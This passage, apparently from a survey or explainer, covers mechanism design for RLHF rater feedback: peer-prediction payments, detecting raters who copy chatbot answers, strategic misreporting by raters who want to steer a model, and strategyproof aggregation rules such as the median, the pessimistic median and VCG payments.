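The bonus-penalty payment suits projects where each rater judges a single pair, and it assumes that all raters are equally reliable. The Kendall tau mechanism allows some raters to be more careful than others, but it can pay only for pairs that at least two raters have ranked. It also works for shortlists and tiers such as "accept", "borderline" and "reject".

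Another proposal, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is at an earlier stage. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan announced it in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025) as a way to reward both effort and honesty in pairwise comparisons for RLHF. They defined three properties a good mechanism should have and said they hoped to prove their proposal has all three.

### Bonuses and cautious raters

Most of these guarantees concern a rater's average score. They apply if her pay rises by the same amount for each additional point and she is indifferent to risk. Many projects instead pay a bonus for scores above a threshold or drop raters who score below it, which can make dishonesty the safer choice.

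Suppose two raters from the original table judge two tasks under correlated agreement, and the developer compares every report with the other rater's reports on both tasks. A rater who always says "longer" without reading the answers scores 0. An honest rater has an 11.5% chance of scoring +1, a 2% chance of scoring −1 and otherwise scores 0. Her average is higher, but if the project dismisses anyone with a negative score, she risks dismissal and the rater who always says "longer" does not.

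A mechanism avoids this problem if honesty is *stochastically dominant*, meaning that when her peers are honest, a rater is at least as likely to reach any given score by reporting honestly as by misreporting. The developer can then use any bonus that rises with the score without giving cautious raters a reason to lie.

Chen and colleagues prove that the Kendall tau mechanism has this property. They start from any dishonest ranking and repeatedly swap two neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order, until the ranking matches what the rater thinks. Each swap changes only one comparison, and her peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order, so high scores become at least as likely as before.

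Zhang, Pennock and colleagues offer ways to get the same protection in other settings. The simplest is a lottery for a fixed prize, in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the score. Any mechanism that rewards honesty on average then becomes stochastically dominant, because only the chance of winning matters. But the lottery discards most of the information in the score. If a score of −1 gives no chance of winning and a score of 1 guarantees it, an honest rater from the original table wins about 55% of the time, while one who always says "longer" wins 50%.

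Their *enforced agreement* method does much better when there are two possible answers. The developer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a rater's reports, for example 82 times for "longer" and 18 for "shorter". If a rater says "longer" 100 times, the scoring program changes 18 of those reports at random to "shorter", then counts how many of the 100 match a peer's. She will match about 70 times on average. An honest rater who said "longer" 82 times will match about 80 times. A bonus for at least 75 matches would go to about 93% of these honest raters and 15% of those who always say "longer".

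The method does not require opinions to be self-dominating, so it works even when raters who prefer the shorter answer expect most of their peers to disagree. It requires only the weaker condition that a peer is more likely to prefer the shorter answer if the rater does than if the rater prefers the longer one. In the table, those chances are 44% and 12%.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues tested it with simulated raters who agreed with each other as often as real people had when judging whether chemical compounds were suitable to make. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed a smaller budget to produce a given level of effort than the other stochastically dominant methods they tried. Threshold bonuses had the greatest advantage over pay that rises steadily with the score when the target effort was high.

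### Tests on sushi rankings

Researchers have tested both the comparison and ranking mechanisms on real preferences, but without paying anyone under the rules. They took a public dataset in which people in Japan had ranked ten kinds of sushi and calculated what each person would have earned.

Chen, Feng and Yu found that the 5,000 people would have earned an average of 0.138 under the bonus-penalty payment, on a scale from −2 to 2, and that 78.5% would have earned a positive amount. When they replaced people's choices with coin tosses, only about half the payments were positive. The result held up fairly well even though only 77% of the possible sets of three kinds of sushi satisfied strong transitivity. In six smaller groups chosen by sex, age and region, between 70% and 84% of people would have earned a positive amount.

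More than a fifth of people with real opinions would have earned nothing or lost money. Some were probably unlucky, because each person's payment was an average of 100 random draws, with a standard error of roughly 0.14, about the same size as the average payment. Others may have had unusual tastes.

Chen and colleagues tested the Kendall tau mechanism on random samples of 25 people from the same dataset. Real rankings generally earned more than random, scrambled or reversed ones, but the theory requires honesty to be better at every possible mark, and it was not. As they swapped more neighbouring items in one person's ranking, that person's average payment fell. In simulations, a loss of care changed the Kendall tau score more, relative to its random variation, than it changed any of the six alternatives they tried, at least when there were many items to rank.

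People would probably score higher by ranking sushi by popularity than by their own tastes, though none of the tests measured this. In this dataset, the majority's preferences never form a circle, so they make up a single ranking. On every pair, that ranking agrees with a randomly chosen person at least as often as any other ranking does. Someone who knew the popular order could therefore expect to score at least as well by reporting it as by reporting her own tastes, and usually better. The same would be true of a rater who could guess which chatbot answers most people like.

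### When raters hold opposed values

The sushi example is a mild case of a general problem. The mechanisms for comparisons assume that raters see noisy versions of the same ranking. If groups of raters have opposite preferences, careful members of the smaller group can lose money for being honest.

Suppose each task asks raters to choose between a diplomatic answer and a blunt one. Eighty per cent of raters value diplomacy and choose the diplomatic answer 90% of the time. The other 20% value bluntness and choose the blunt answer 90% of the time. The answers appear in random order, and the developer records each choice as "first" or "second", so chance agreement is 50%.

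| | Agreement with a random peer | Score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rater in the majority | 69% | +0.19 |
| Honest rater in the minority | 31% | −0.19 |
| Anyone who always picks the diplomatic answer | 74% | +0.24 |

At a dollar a point, an honest member of the majority gains $38 over 200 tasks, and an honest member of the minority loses $38. The minority rater could instead gain $48 by always picking the diplomatic answer. If she does that or leaves the project, the developer will underestimate how many people prefer bluntness.

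Recording choices as "diplomatic" or "blunt" removes the penalty, because the subtraction then accounts for each rater's general habits. But everyone's score becomes 0, so nobody has a reason to read the answers.

Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge the problem. They think it is reasonable to assume that raters are broadly alike when they judge the quality of language models' answers, but not when they judge political questions. In their example of opposed groups, someone who wants a phone with the newest technology might misreport her preferences if the developer compares her with two people who care more about price and reliability.

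The first part of that view is too optimistic for many preference datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that people often disagreed seriously about chatbot answers, including over their length. Some of this disagreement could be noise, but people can also have different tastes in length.

A developer can check the assumption by counting how often each pair of raters agrees. If all raters see a noisy version of the same order and do at least as well as a coin toss, every pair should agree at least half the time in the long run. In the diplomacy example, two honest raters from opposite groups agree only 18% of the time, or on about 9 of 50 shared tasks. Two raters tossing coins would have about a three in a million chance of agreeing on 9 or fewer of 50 tasks.

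Once the developer knows the groups, it can compare raters only with others in the same group. These raters agree 82% of the time, so each scores 0.32. The developer can also compare raters from opposite groups and count disagreement as a match, which is similar to correlated agreement. Such pairs disagree 82% of the time, so each honest rater again scores 0.32. Predictable disagreement can be as good a sign of careful reading as agreement. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) mentions a later method that combines correlated agreement with grouping similar raters and needs fewer reports to learn how different people's answers are related.

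Chen, Feng and Yu tried a related idea on Last.fm, a music site where users list their friends. They calculated what 1,892 users would earn under a rule that rewarded them for agreeing with a friend about whether they listened to an artist and penalised them for agreeing with someone who was not a friend. For Lady Gaga, the average payment was 0.37, and 76% of users would have earned a positive amount. The average for the Beatles was 0.14, so friendship predicts some tastes much better than others. Most rating projects don't have a friendship network, but they could ask raters about their preferences before the work starts.

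Grouping raters by their answers gives them a new way to game the payments. If many raters always pick the longer answer, they will look like a group with a strong shared taste and be paid well when compared with one another. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer, as one contractor told Cox they had done, will disagree with everyone predictably, and a rule that counts predictable disagreement as a match would pay that person in full. All these mechanisms assume that raters care only about their pay, but a saboteur also cares about how the trained model turns out. Before paying for disagreement, the developer therefore needs someone to read a sample of the disputed answers and ask raters on both sides to explain their choices.

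## Detecting raters who copy an AI's answers

Raters who are paid for agreeing with one another can do so without reading the comparisons if they all paste them into the same chatbot. An answer that takes so little effort to get is called a *cheap signal*.

Suppose raters compare two answers in random order, each of which is better half the time. Honest raters pick the better one 89% of the time, a chatbot does so 76% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two honest raters then agree on 80% of tasks, an honest rater and one who copies the chatbot agree on 70%, and two copiers agree on all of them. If raters are paid for agreement, a rater earns more by copying once more than a quarter of her peers copy, even before counting the time she saves. Ordinary correlated agreement subtracts the rate at which two raters agree across different tasks, but that rate is 50% for every pair,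 so the incentive to copy stays the same.

Raters who copy from different models may also give matching answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another. More accurate models shared more errors. Neither study tested preferences, so the figures for rating work could be different.

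Programs that detect AI-written text can't identify a copied click on "first", because they rely on patterns in wording and a click has none. Even written answers are hard to classify when they are short. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents complete whole surveys in the style of particular real respondents. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI submission a higher suspicion score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and most detectors scored between 0.5 and 0.65.

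### Grouping tasks by the AI's answer

The developer can ask a chatbot too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use this to pay raters only for agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain. Their method, *conditioned correlated agreement*, works like this:

1. The developer has a language model do the tasks and records its answers.
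2. It groups the tasks by those answers. All tasks on which the model said "first" go into one group, and all tasks on which it said "second" go into another.
3. For each task a rater has judged, the developer picks a random peer who also judged it. The rater gains a point if their reports match.
4. The developer picks another task from the same group that the peer judged. The rater loses a point if her report on the original task matches the peer's report on this one.
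5. The developer averages the results within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

With more than two options, the developer decides which reports match as in ordinary correlated agreement, but separately for each group.

In the group of tasks where the chatbot answered "first", a copier always says "first". Her peer is just as likely to say "first" on one task in the group as on another, so her gains and losses cancel out. Honest raters still gain, because they tend to notice the chatbot's errors on the same tasks.

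| Pair of raters | Agree on the same task | Agree on any two tasks | Ordinary score | Agree on two tasks in the same group | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 58% | 0.22 |
| Honest rater and copier | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

An honest rater also scores 0 when the developer pairs her with a copier. If half her peers copy, her average falls to 0.11, but copiers still average 0.

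### What the method assumes

The zeros depend on the chatbot giving everyone the same answer, but real models vary from run to run. Suppose the chatbot has a fixed answer on 80% of tasks and picks between two answers at random, with equal odds, on the rest. Two copiers who query it separately then agree on 90% of the tasks in a group. If we instead compare one copier's answer on one task with the other's answer on a different task in the group, they agree 82% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.08.

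Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two strong assumptions, no use of a chatbot can raise a rater's expected score above the honest score by more than a small margin. The first assumption is that once the developer knows its own chatbot's answer, a copier's AI answer reveals almost nothing more about the right answer. The second is that two copiers' answers are almost independent of each other, given the right answer and the answer from the developer's chatbot. The result covers all such cheating, including by a rater who forms her own view and then blends it with the chatbot's.

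A weaker assumption is enough to deter *naive* cheating, in which a rater judges some tasks honestly and copies or guesses on the rest, ignoring her own view. Within each group, two honest raters' answers must be more closely related than either two copiers' answers or a copier's and an honest rater's. The chatbot that sometimes tosses a coin meets this assumption, since 0.08 is less than 0.22, but not the strong assumptions.

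Blending can raise raters' scores when the strong assumptions fail. In one version of the paper's counterexample, two honest raters agree on 90% of the tasks in a group and score 0.28. If each instead answers "yes" whenever her own judgment or her chatbot's answer is "yes", they agree on every task and score 0.32. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies complicated and unlikely. But a rater who looks at the chatbot's answer and overrules it only when she feels sure is also blending, and that seems an ordinary way to work.

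Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions by querying each of five models three times per task. They treated one run as the developer's and the other two as copiers', and compared these with pairs of human labels. The strong assumptions failed because copiers' answers stayed correlated even when every run came from the same model. The weaker one generally held if the developer used the same model as the copiers. The one exception was GPT-4 on preference judgments, where the paper's measure of leftover correlation was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two people. This exception matters because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and RLHF depends on preference judgments.

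### Tests with simulated copiers

The tests used two public datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, ordinary and expert labellers from Prolific had made 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, on a five-point scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better".

Nobody knows which of these labellers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of each crowd reported a model's answers, up to a fifth guessed, and up to a fifth gave the most common label 90% of the time. AUC is the chance that an honest labeller outscores a cheater of any kind. The table shows the averages for the preference data. "Error-rate model" is a standard statistical method that uses the pattern of everyone's answers to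 estimate how often each labeller is wrong.

| Model that copiers used | Simple agreement | Ordinary correlated agreement | Error-rate model | Conditioned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The conditioned method was clearly better only against GPT-4, but the difference was large. In about a tenth of the crowds with GPT-4 copiers, ordinary correlated agreement had an AUC of 0.43 or less, so cheaters usually outscored honest people. For the conditioned method, the AUC in the worst tenth of crowds was 0.77 or less. Its main advantage is that it rarely fails badly, which helps a developer who doesn't know how many people are copying or from what. On the social media comments, it beat ordinary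 correlated agreement by only one or two points against GPT-4, but by more against most of the other models.

GPT-4 on preference data was also the case that violated the weaker assumption. The method could still work there because copiers made up at most a fifth of the raters, so the developer mostly compared them with honest peers. The test doesn't show what would happen if most raters copied.

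The method beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model, even when the developer had AI answers for only half the tasks. But at an AUC of 0.85, a randomly chosen cheater outscores a randomly chosen honest labeller 15% of the time, so a low score justifies reviewing someone's work but not dismissing them.

### Different models, edited answers and honest agreement

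The developer may guess wrong about which model raters copy. In the example, suppose copiers use a model that agrees with the developer's on only 80% of tasks. Two copiers then score 0.32, more than two honest raters, and copying scores higher than honesty once about 37% of peers copy. That threshold is still better than the 25% without grouping.

Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater several times, grouping the tasks by a different candidate model's answers each time, and keeping the lowest score. An honest rater should do reasonably well every time, but a copier should do badly when the tasks are grouped by the answers of the model they copied. This worked in simulations where copiers chose between two models and the developer had both. If every copier uses a different model, older methods may catch them as outliers, but only if the models disagree. The evidence on shared errors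 suggests that models will disagree less often as they improve.

Raters who edit a chatbot's answers, rather than copying them all, are harder to detect. A rater who copies half her answers and judges the other half honestly scores about 0.11 against honest peers, but someone who honestly agrees with the chatbot more often than most people do might get the same score. A careful rater who agreed with it on every task would score 0, the same as a copier, because the method measures what a rater adds to the chatbot's answers, not whether she used one.

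If the developer drops everyone with a low score, it will lose some honest people whose tastes resemble the model's, and the remaining data will exaggerate how often people disagree with AI. Dropping raters who disagree with a reward model causes the opposite bias, but a developer that uses both filters can't assume the two biases cancel out. It would be safer to give low scorers a few new comparisons and ask them to explain their choices on a call.

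### As models approach human judgment

The method pays raters for information that the chatbot's answers don't provide, so honest raters' scores fall as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the example picked the better answer 90% of the time instead of 76%, two honest raters would score 0.11 instead of 0.22, and the developer would have to double the pay per point to keep the same incentive. If the chatbot were always right, the raters would still agree on 80% of tasks, but their answers to different tasks in the same group would also match 80% of the time, so they would score 0 even though they were as careful and accurate as before.

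On some tasks, human and AI answers may already be hard to tell apart. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 models and three human coders classified texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, and 12 of the models had alphas with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same 12 models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts.

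The coders were the three authors, who hadn't trained together, so an experienced team might have agreed more. Applying written definitions is also different from choosing a preferred answer. But on work like this, a developer could struggle to tell a rater who copies an AI from a careful one by their answers alone.

Zhang and colleagues warn of a worse problem if models become much better than people. Any agreement left after grouping might then come from mistakes that people share, and the method would pay raters for making them.

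Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts on which models disagree. A developer could also spend its rating budget on these texts, since a single chatbot's answer is least reliable on them. However, careful people also disagree most about these texts, so agreement between raters would be a weak basis for pay.

### Bans, blocks and copying flags

A developer can also try to prevent copying. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, paid people on Prolific to read Reddit posts and judge how distressed the writers were. They told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents (AI programs that can operate a web page) and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text. They removed anyone flagged during the practice round and discarded flagged judgments from the main task. The screening flagged 38% of the people who started.

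Aquilina and colleagues don't report how many of those people had used AI. Someone might copy a phrase to translate it or look it up, and someone who photographs the screen with a phone wouldn't be flagged.

A 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, in which people summarised abstracts, gives a rough idea of the error rates. In the study, 53% of people copied text. A classifier judged 55% of their summaries to be AI-written, compared with 9% of the rest. If the classifier was right, flagging everyone who copied would have caught about 87% of AI users and wrongly flagged 36% of everyone else. People have more innocent reasons to copy text when summarising than when choosing between two answers, so rating work might produce fewer false alarms.

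Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking copy and paste makes cheating harder but removes a useful sign of it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording attempts to copy even when the page blocks them, and suggests tracking mouse movements and how often people switch windows.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used signs like these in surveys of 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected under 10% of participants of using AI on Prolific in some conditions and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who had been asked not to use it, although with so few people the true rate could have been as high as 7%. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers. Because they had no independent record of who used AI, they couldn't measure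 how often these signs were wrong in their surveys. In separate trials, browser agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, so it is worth asking respondents directly whether they are AI.

Wang and colleagues knew which submissions came from agents. They looked at behaviour across a whole survey, such as how much the length of a respondent's answers varied and how many optional questions they answered. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, this method caught 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best text detectors. If 200 of 1,000 submissions came from agents, it would flag about 55 agents and 40 people. The method also needs several written answers per person, so it can't be used on a project that collects only clicks.

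### Allowing declared help

On some tasks, the developer doesn't need to know what a person would think without help. A rater checking whether a cited study exists, for example, may do better with a chatbot that can search the web. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who mostly work on language processing. Of the 120 who said when workers' use of AI was acceptable, about half accepted it for some purposes, such as polishing language, factual questions or checking AI drafts. Another third accepted it mainly in studies of AI use itself, and 12% said it was never acceptable.

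The best argument for letting raters use AI if they declare it is that the developer then knows which work involved it. When reviewers can't reliably enforce a ban, people who use AI have a reason to hide it, and the developer can't separate their work from the rest. Velutharambath and colleagues advise giving examples of what is and isn't allowed, and recording which tool each person used, for what, and how much. The developer also has to pay the same for declared and unaided work, or people will stop declaring their AI use.

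AI help can distort raters' opinions even when they declare it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Testing the model against those labels raised its score on some categories by up to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

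A developer that wants raters to give independent opinions and also check facts can split the task. The rater first records her preference, then consults the chatbot and says whether she has changed her mind and why. The developer can train on the first answer as her own judgment and use the second to find factual errors she missed. It should not base her pay on whether the two answers match, because that would give her a reason to consult the chatbot before giving her first answer.

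## Combining reports from people who want to steer the model

The payment rules in the last few sections assume that raters care only about what they earn. A rater who also cares how the trained model behaves may misreport her views even if it costs her money. Whether misreporting moves the model in the direction she wants depends on how the developer combines the reports.

Suppose three raters again score how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, but their true values are now 2, 4 and 9. Each wants the model to end up as close as possible to her own value. If the developer trains the model towards the mean, honest reports give 5. The rater at 9 can report 10, which raises the mean to 5.33. The rater at 2 can respond by reporting 0, which lowers it to 4.67. The rater at 4 then reports 2, which brings the mean to the 4 she wanted. All three reports are now false, and no rater can do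 better by changing hers.

If the developer uses the median, honest reports give 4. The rater at 9 can report anything from 4 to 10 without changing the median, and a report below 4 would pull the model further from what she wants. The rater at 2 faces the same situation in reverse, and the rater at 4 already has what she wants. The median is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that no rater gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin published the classic result in 1980. It applies when each person likes an outcome less the further it lies from her favourite value.

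The median does not depend on how far away the rater at 9 is. If each rater's dissatisfaction equals their distance from the result, the median is still the better compromise, with a total dissatisfaction of 7 compared with 8 for the mean. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of that distance, the mean is better, with a total of 26 compared with 29 for the median. Using the median also assumes that each person reports once. If the rater at 9 opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each, the median rises to 9.

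### Exaggerating without numbers

In RLHF, raters usually choose between answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that a reward model trained on pooled choices can act like a *Borda count*. This voting rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

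Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C, and the other two prefer B to A and A to C. A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two raters who like B best pretend to prefer C to A, A's total falls to 6 and B has the most wins, with 7.

Raters can also overstate how strongly they feel. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses, so a rater who slightly prefers one style, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, can make her preference look stronger by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this gives her more influence over the model. They show that a model trained on pooled choices has the same average effect on people as one that answers each question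 by picking a rater at random and copying her choice. With ten raters and a single question, the exaggeration raises the model's chance of giving her preferred answer by 4 percentage points.

A rater who always picks the answer she prefers can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if every rater is like this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also shows that RLHF comes close to being strategyproof when raters are decisive on every question the model will face. Exaggeration therefore matters most on questions where honest raters would be torn.

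Lying still worked in the Borda example, even though its five raters were perfectly decisive. This result differs from that of Wojtowicz and colleagues because the developer uses the rewards differently. They assume that the finished model chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts, whereas the Borda example assumes that it always gives the highest-scoring of three. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high-scoring answers but penalises drift, so real systems probably fall somewhere in between.

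### Protecting the worst-off rater

A developer who worries about neglecting minorities might use MaxMin-RLHF, a method that chooses the model that makes the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show with a small example that raters can manipulate this method.

Suppose answers differ in two features, detail and warmth. Option a has half a point of each, written (1/2, 1/2), and option b has (3/4, 0). Ana cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0). Ben cares equally about both, so his weights are (1/2, 1/2). A rater's *return* from an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight on it.

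| | Return from a | Return from b |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben's true weights (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Ana's false report (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the lowest return is 1/2 under *a* and 3/8 under *b*, so the rule selects *a*. If Ana pretends to dislike warmth, her reported return under *a* drops to 0. The lowest reported return under *b* is still 3/8, so the rule selects *b*. Ana's true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Ben's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The lie raises their combined return from 1 to 1.125, but it hurts Ben, who is now the worst-off person, the one the rule was supposed to protect.

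If the developer can mix the two options, the rule uses b four-sevenths of the time after Ana lies. Her return is then 0.64, still more than she would get by being honest.

Maximising the total return doesn't solve the problem, and a single dishonest rater can do far more damage. Suppose option a has one point of accuracy, while option b has no accuracy but plenty of emojis, which nobody cares about. Nine raters each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, so option a's total return is 9. A tenth rater cares only that option b is chosen, which is worth 0.01 to her. She reports a weight of 10 on emojis by choosing the answer with more of them almost every time. Option b now appears to be worth 10, so it wins, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the achievable welfare.

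This trick works because the honest raters expressed mild preferences on a scale that allowed much stronger ones. A cap of 5 on any weight would have stopped it here, but it would also understate sincere preferences stronger than that.

### What honesty can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof RLHF method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, which they define as the raters' average return. This limit is 20% with five raters and 2.5% with 40, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

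The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem:

1. Treat each candidate as a possible answer. Each rater gets a return of 1 from her favourite, almost 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest.
2. Give the raters' reports to the RLHF method and elect the answer it picks. If nobody can gain by misleading the method, nobody can gain by voting insincerely.
3. Apply the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, a result from the 1970s. If a strategyproof voting rule always picks one winner and at least three candidates can win, it must be a dictatorship that follows the same voter every time.
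4. Find an election that a dictator decides badly. Suppose the dictator likes A best and B almost as much, while four other raters like B best and A least. The dictator picks A, for a total return of about 1, when B would have given almost 5.

A rule that only ever chooses between the same two answers avoids dictatorship, but everyone may dislike both. Choosing the dictator by lottery can also give a poor result. Suppose five raters each value a different favourite at 1, a shared second choice at almost 1, and every other answer at about 0. Whoever wins the lottery picks her own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, even though the shared second choice is worth almost 5.

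These are worst cases, and a randomly chosen dictator does perfectly well when raters agree. The theorem also applies only if raters can rank the answers in almost any order. On the caution scale, someone whose favourite value is 2 can't prefer 9 to 4, and the median works because of that restriction.

### Taking the median of each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to models with many features. They assume that the developer knows which features matter and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. Their *pessimistic median* works like this:

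1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Put a range of plausible weights around each estimate. More comparisons make the range narrower.
3. Take the median weight on each feature across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Score each possible model by its lowest return under any of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

They also assume that the achievable combinations of features form a *hyperrectangle*, a box in many dimensions, so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Suppose three raters' weights on warmth are 2, 0.5 and −3. The median is 0.5, so the model should be as warm as possible. The rater at −3 can't change this by reporting −10.

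In the election used to prove the $1/k$ limit, the possible answer frequencies don't form a box, because giving one answer more often means giving others less often. This is why the limit need not apply to the pessimistic median.

If features are linked, taking the median for each one separately no longer guarantees honest reports. Suppose Ana faces the same two options as before, but with two new colleagues, whose weights on detail and warmth are (0.5, 0.6) and (2, 1.5). The honest medians are 1 for detail and 0.6 for warmth, so a scores 0.8 and b scores 0.75. If Ana reports a weight of 2 on detail instead of 1, the median for detail rises to 2, and b wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Ana gets the option she prefers, although both colleagues prefer a. Linked features are probably normal, since a chatbot can't be as brief as possible and as thorough as possible at once.

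Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights. If a median is close to zero, a small error can flip its sign, and a rater may gain by leaning one way. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain is about

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater and $\kappa$ measures how much of the model's possible behaviour those comparisons leave poorly covered. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If the pairs hardly ever differ in humour, the developer learns little about a rater's weight on it and she has more room to mislead. Accuracy guarantees in RLHF usually require good coverage only of what the best model would do. This guarantee requires coverage of everything the model could do, because a false report might push it anywhere. Raters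 can't affect $\kappa$ through their answers, since the developer chooses the pairs.

If raters are honest, the welfare lost compared with the best model is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best model's behaviour only. The factor of $k$ in the second term makes the guarantee weak in practice. With 40 raters, 10 features, 1,000 comparisons each and $\kappa^*$ at 1, that term is 4. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.6 million comparisons from each rater. (This is an upper limit, and the method might do much better.)

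The first term is the gap between the median and the average, which is supposed to shrink as raters are added, and does if views are spread evenly around the average. But suppose 80% of people have a weight of −1 on some feature and 20% have a weight of 9. The average is 1 and the median is −1, so the method gives the feature a negative weight when it should be positive, and adding raters won't correct it.

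### Charging for influence

Another way to keep people honest is to charge them for influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, that share one model and the cost of training it. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the total value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

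The groups report on a common scale, which prevents extreme claims like the one about emojis. But without payments, a group still gains by misreporting whenever it values some outputs more than others and places some value on all of them. It only has to understate the value of the output it likes least.

The solution adapts the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, under which each group pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If $W_{-i}$ is the total value to everyone except group $i$, minus the drift penalty, group $i$ pays

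$$W_{-i}(\text{best model without } i)-W_{-i}(\text{model chosen})$$

Suppose three departments value two possible models as follows, in thousands of dollars, and the drift penalty is zero:

| Department | Cautious model | Lively model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8 | 0 |
| Support | 0 | 5 |
| Sales | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

The provider chooses the cautious model. Without Legal, it would have chosen the lively one, which is worth $7,000 to Support and Sales together, compared with $1,000 for the cautious one. Legal pays the $6,000 difference and still comes out $2,000 ahead. Support and Sales pay nothing, because removing either would not change the choice.

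If Support claims that the lively model is worth $8,000 to it, that model wins by $10,000 to $9,000. Support then has to pay $7,000, because Legal and Sales get a model worth $2,000 to them instead of one worth $9,000. The lively model is actually worth only $5,000 to Support, so it would have done better to tell the truth.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under their payment scheme, each group's best strategy is to report both its preferences and its size honestly. If the reward models the provider uses are off by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. The payments don't work for a rule that protects the worst-off group, because they depend on adding up values across groups.

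Calculating exact payments requires training another model for each group, to find out what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to reuse versions of the model saved during the main training run, which gives up the strict guarantee of honesty. The other is to train the extra models for less time, which keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative.

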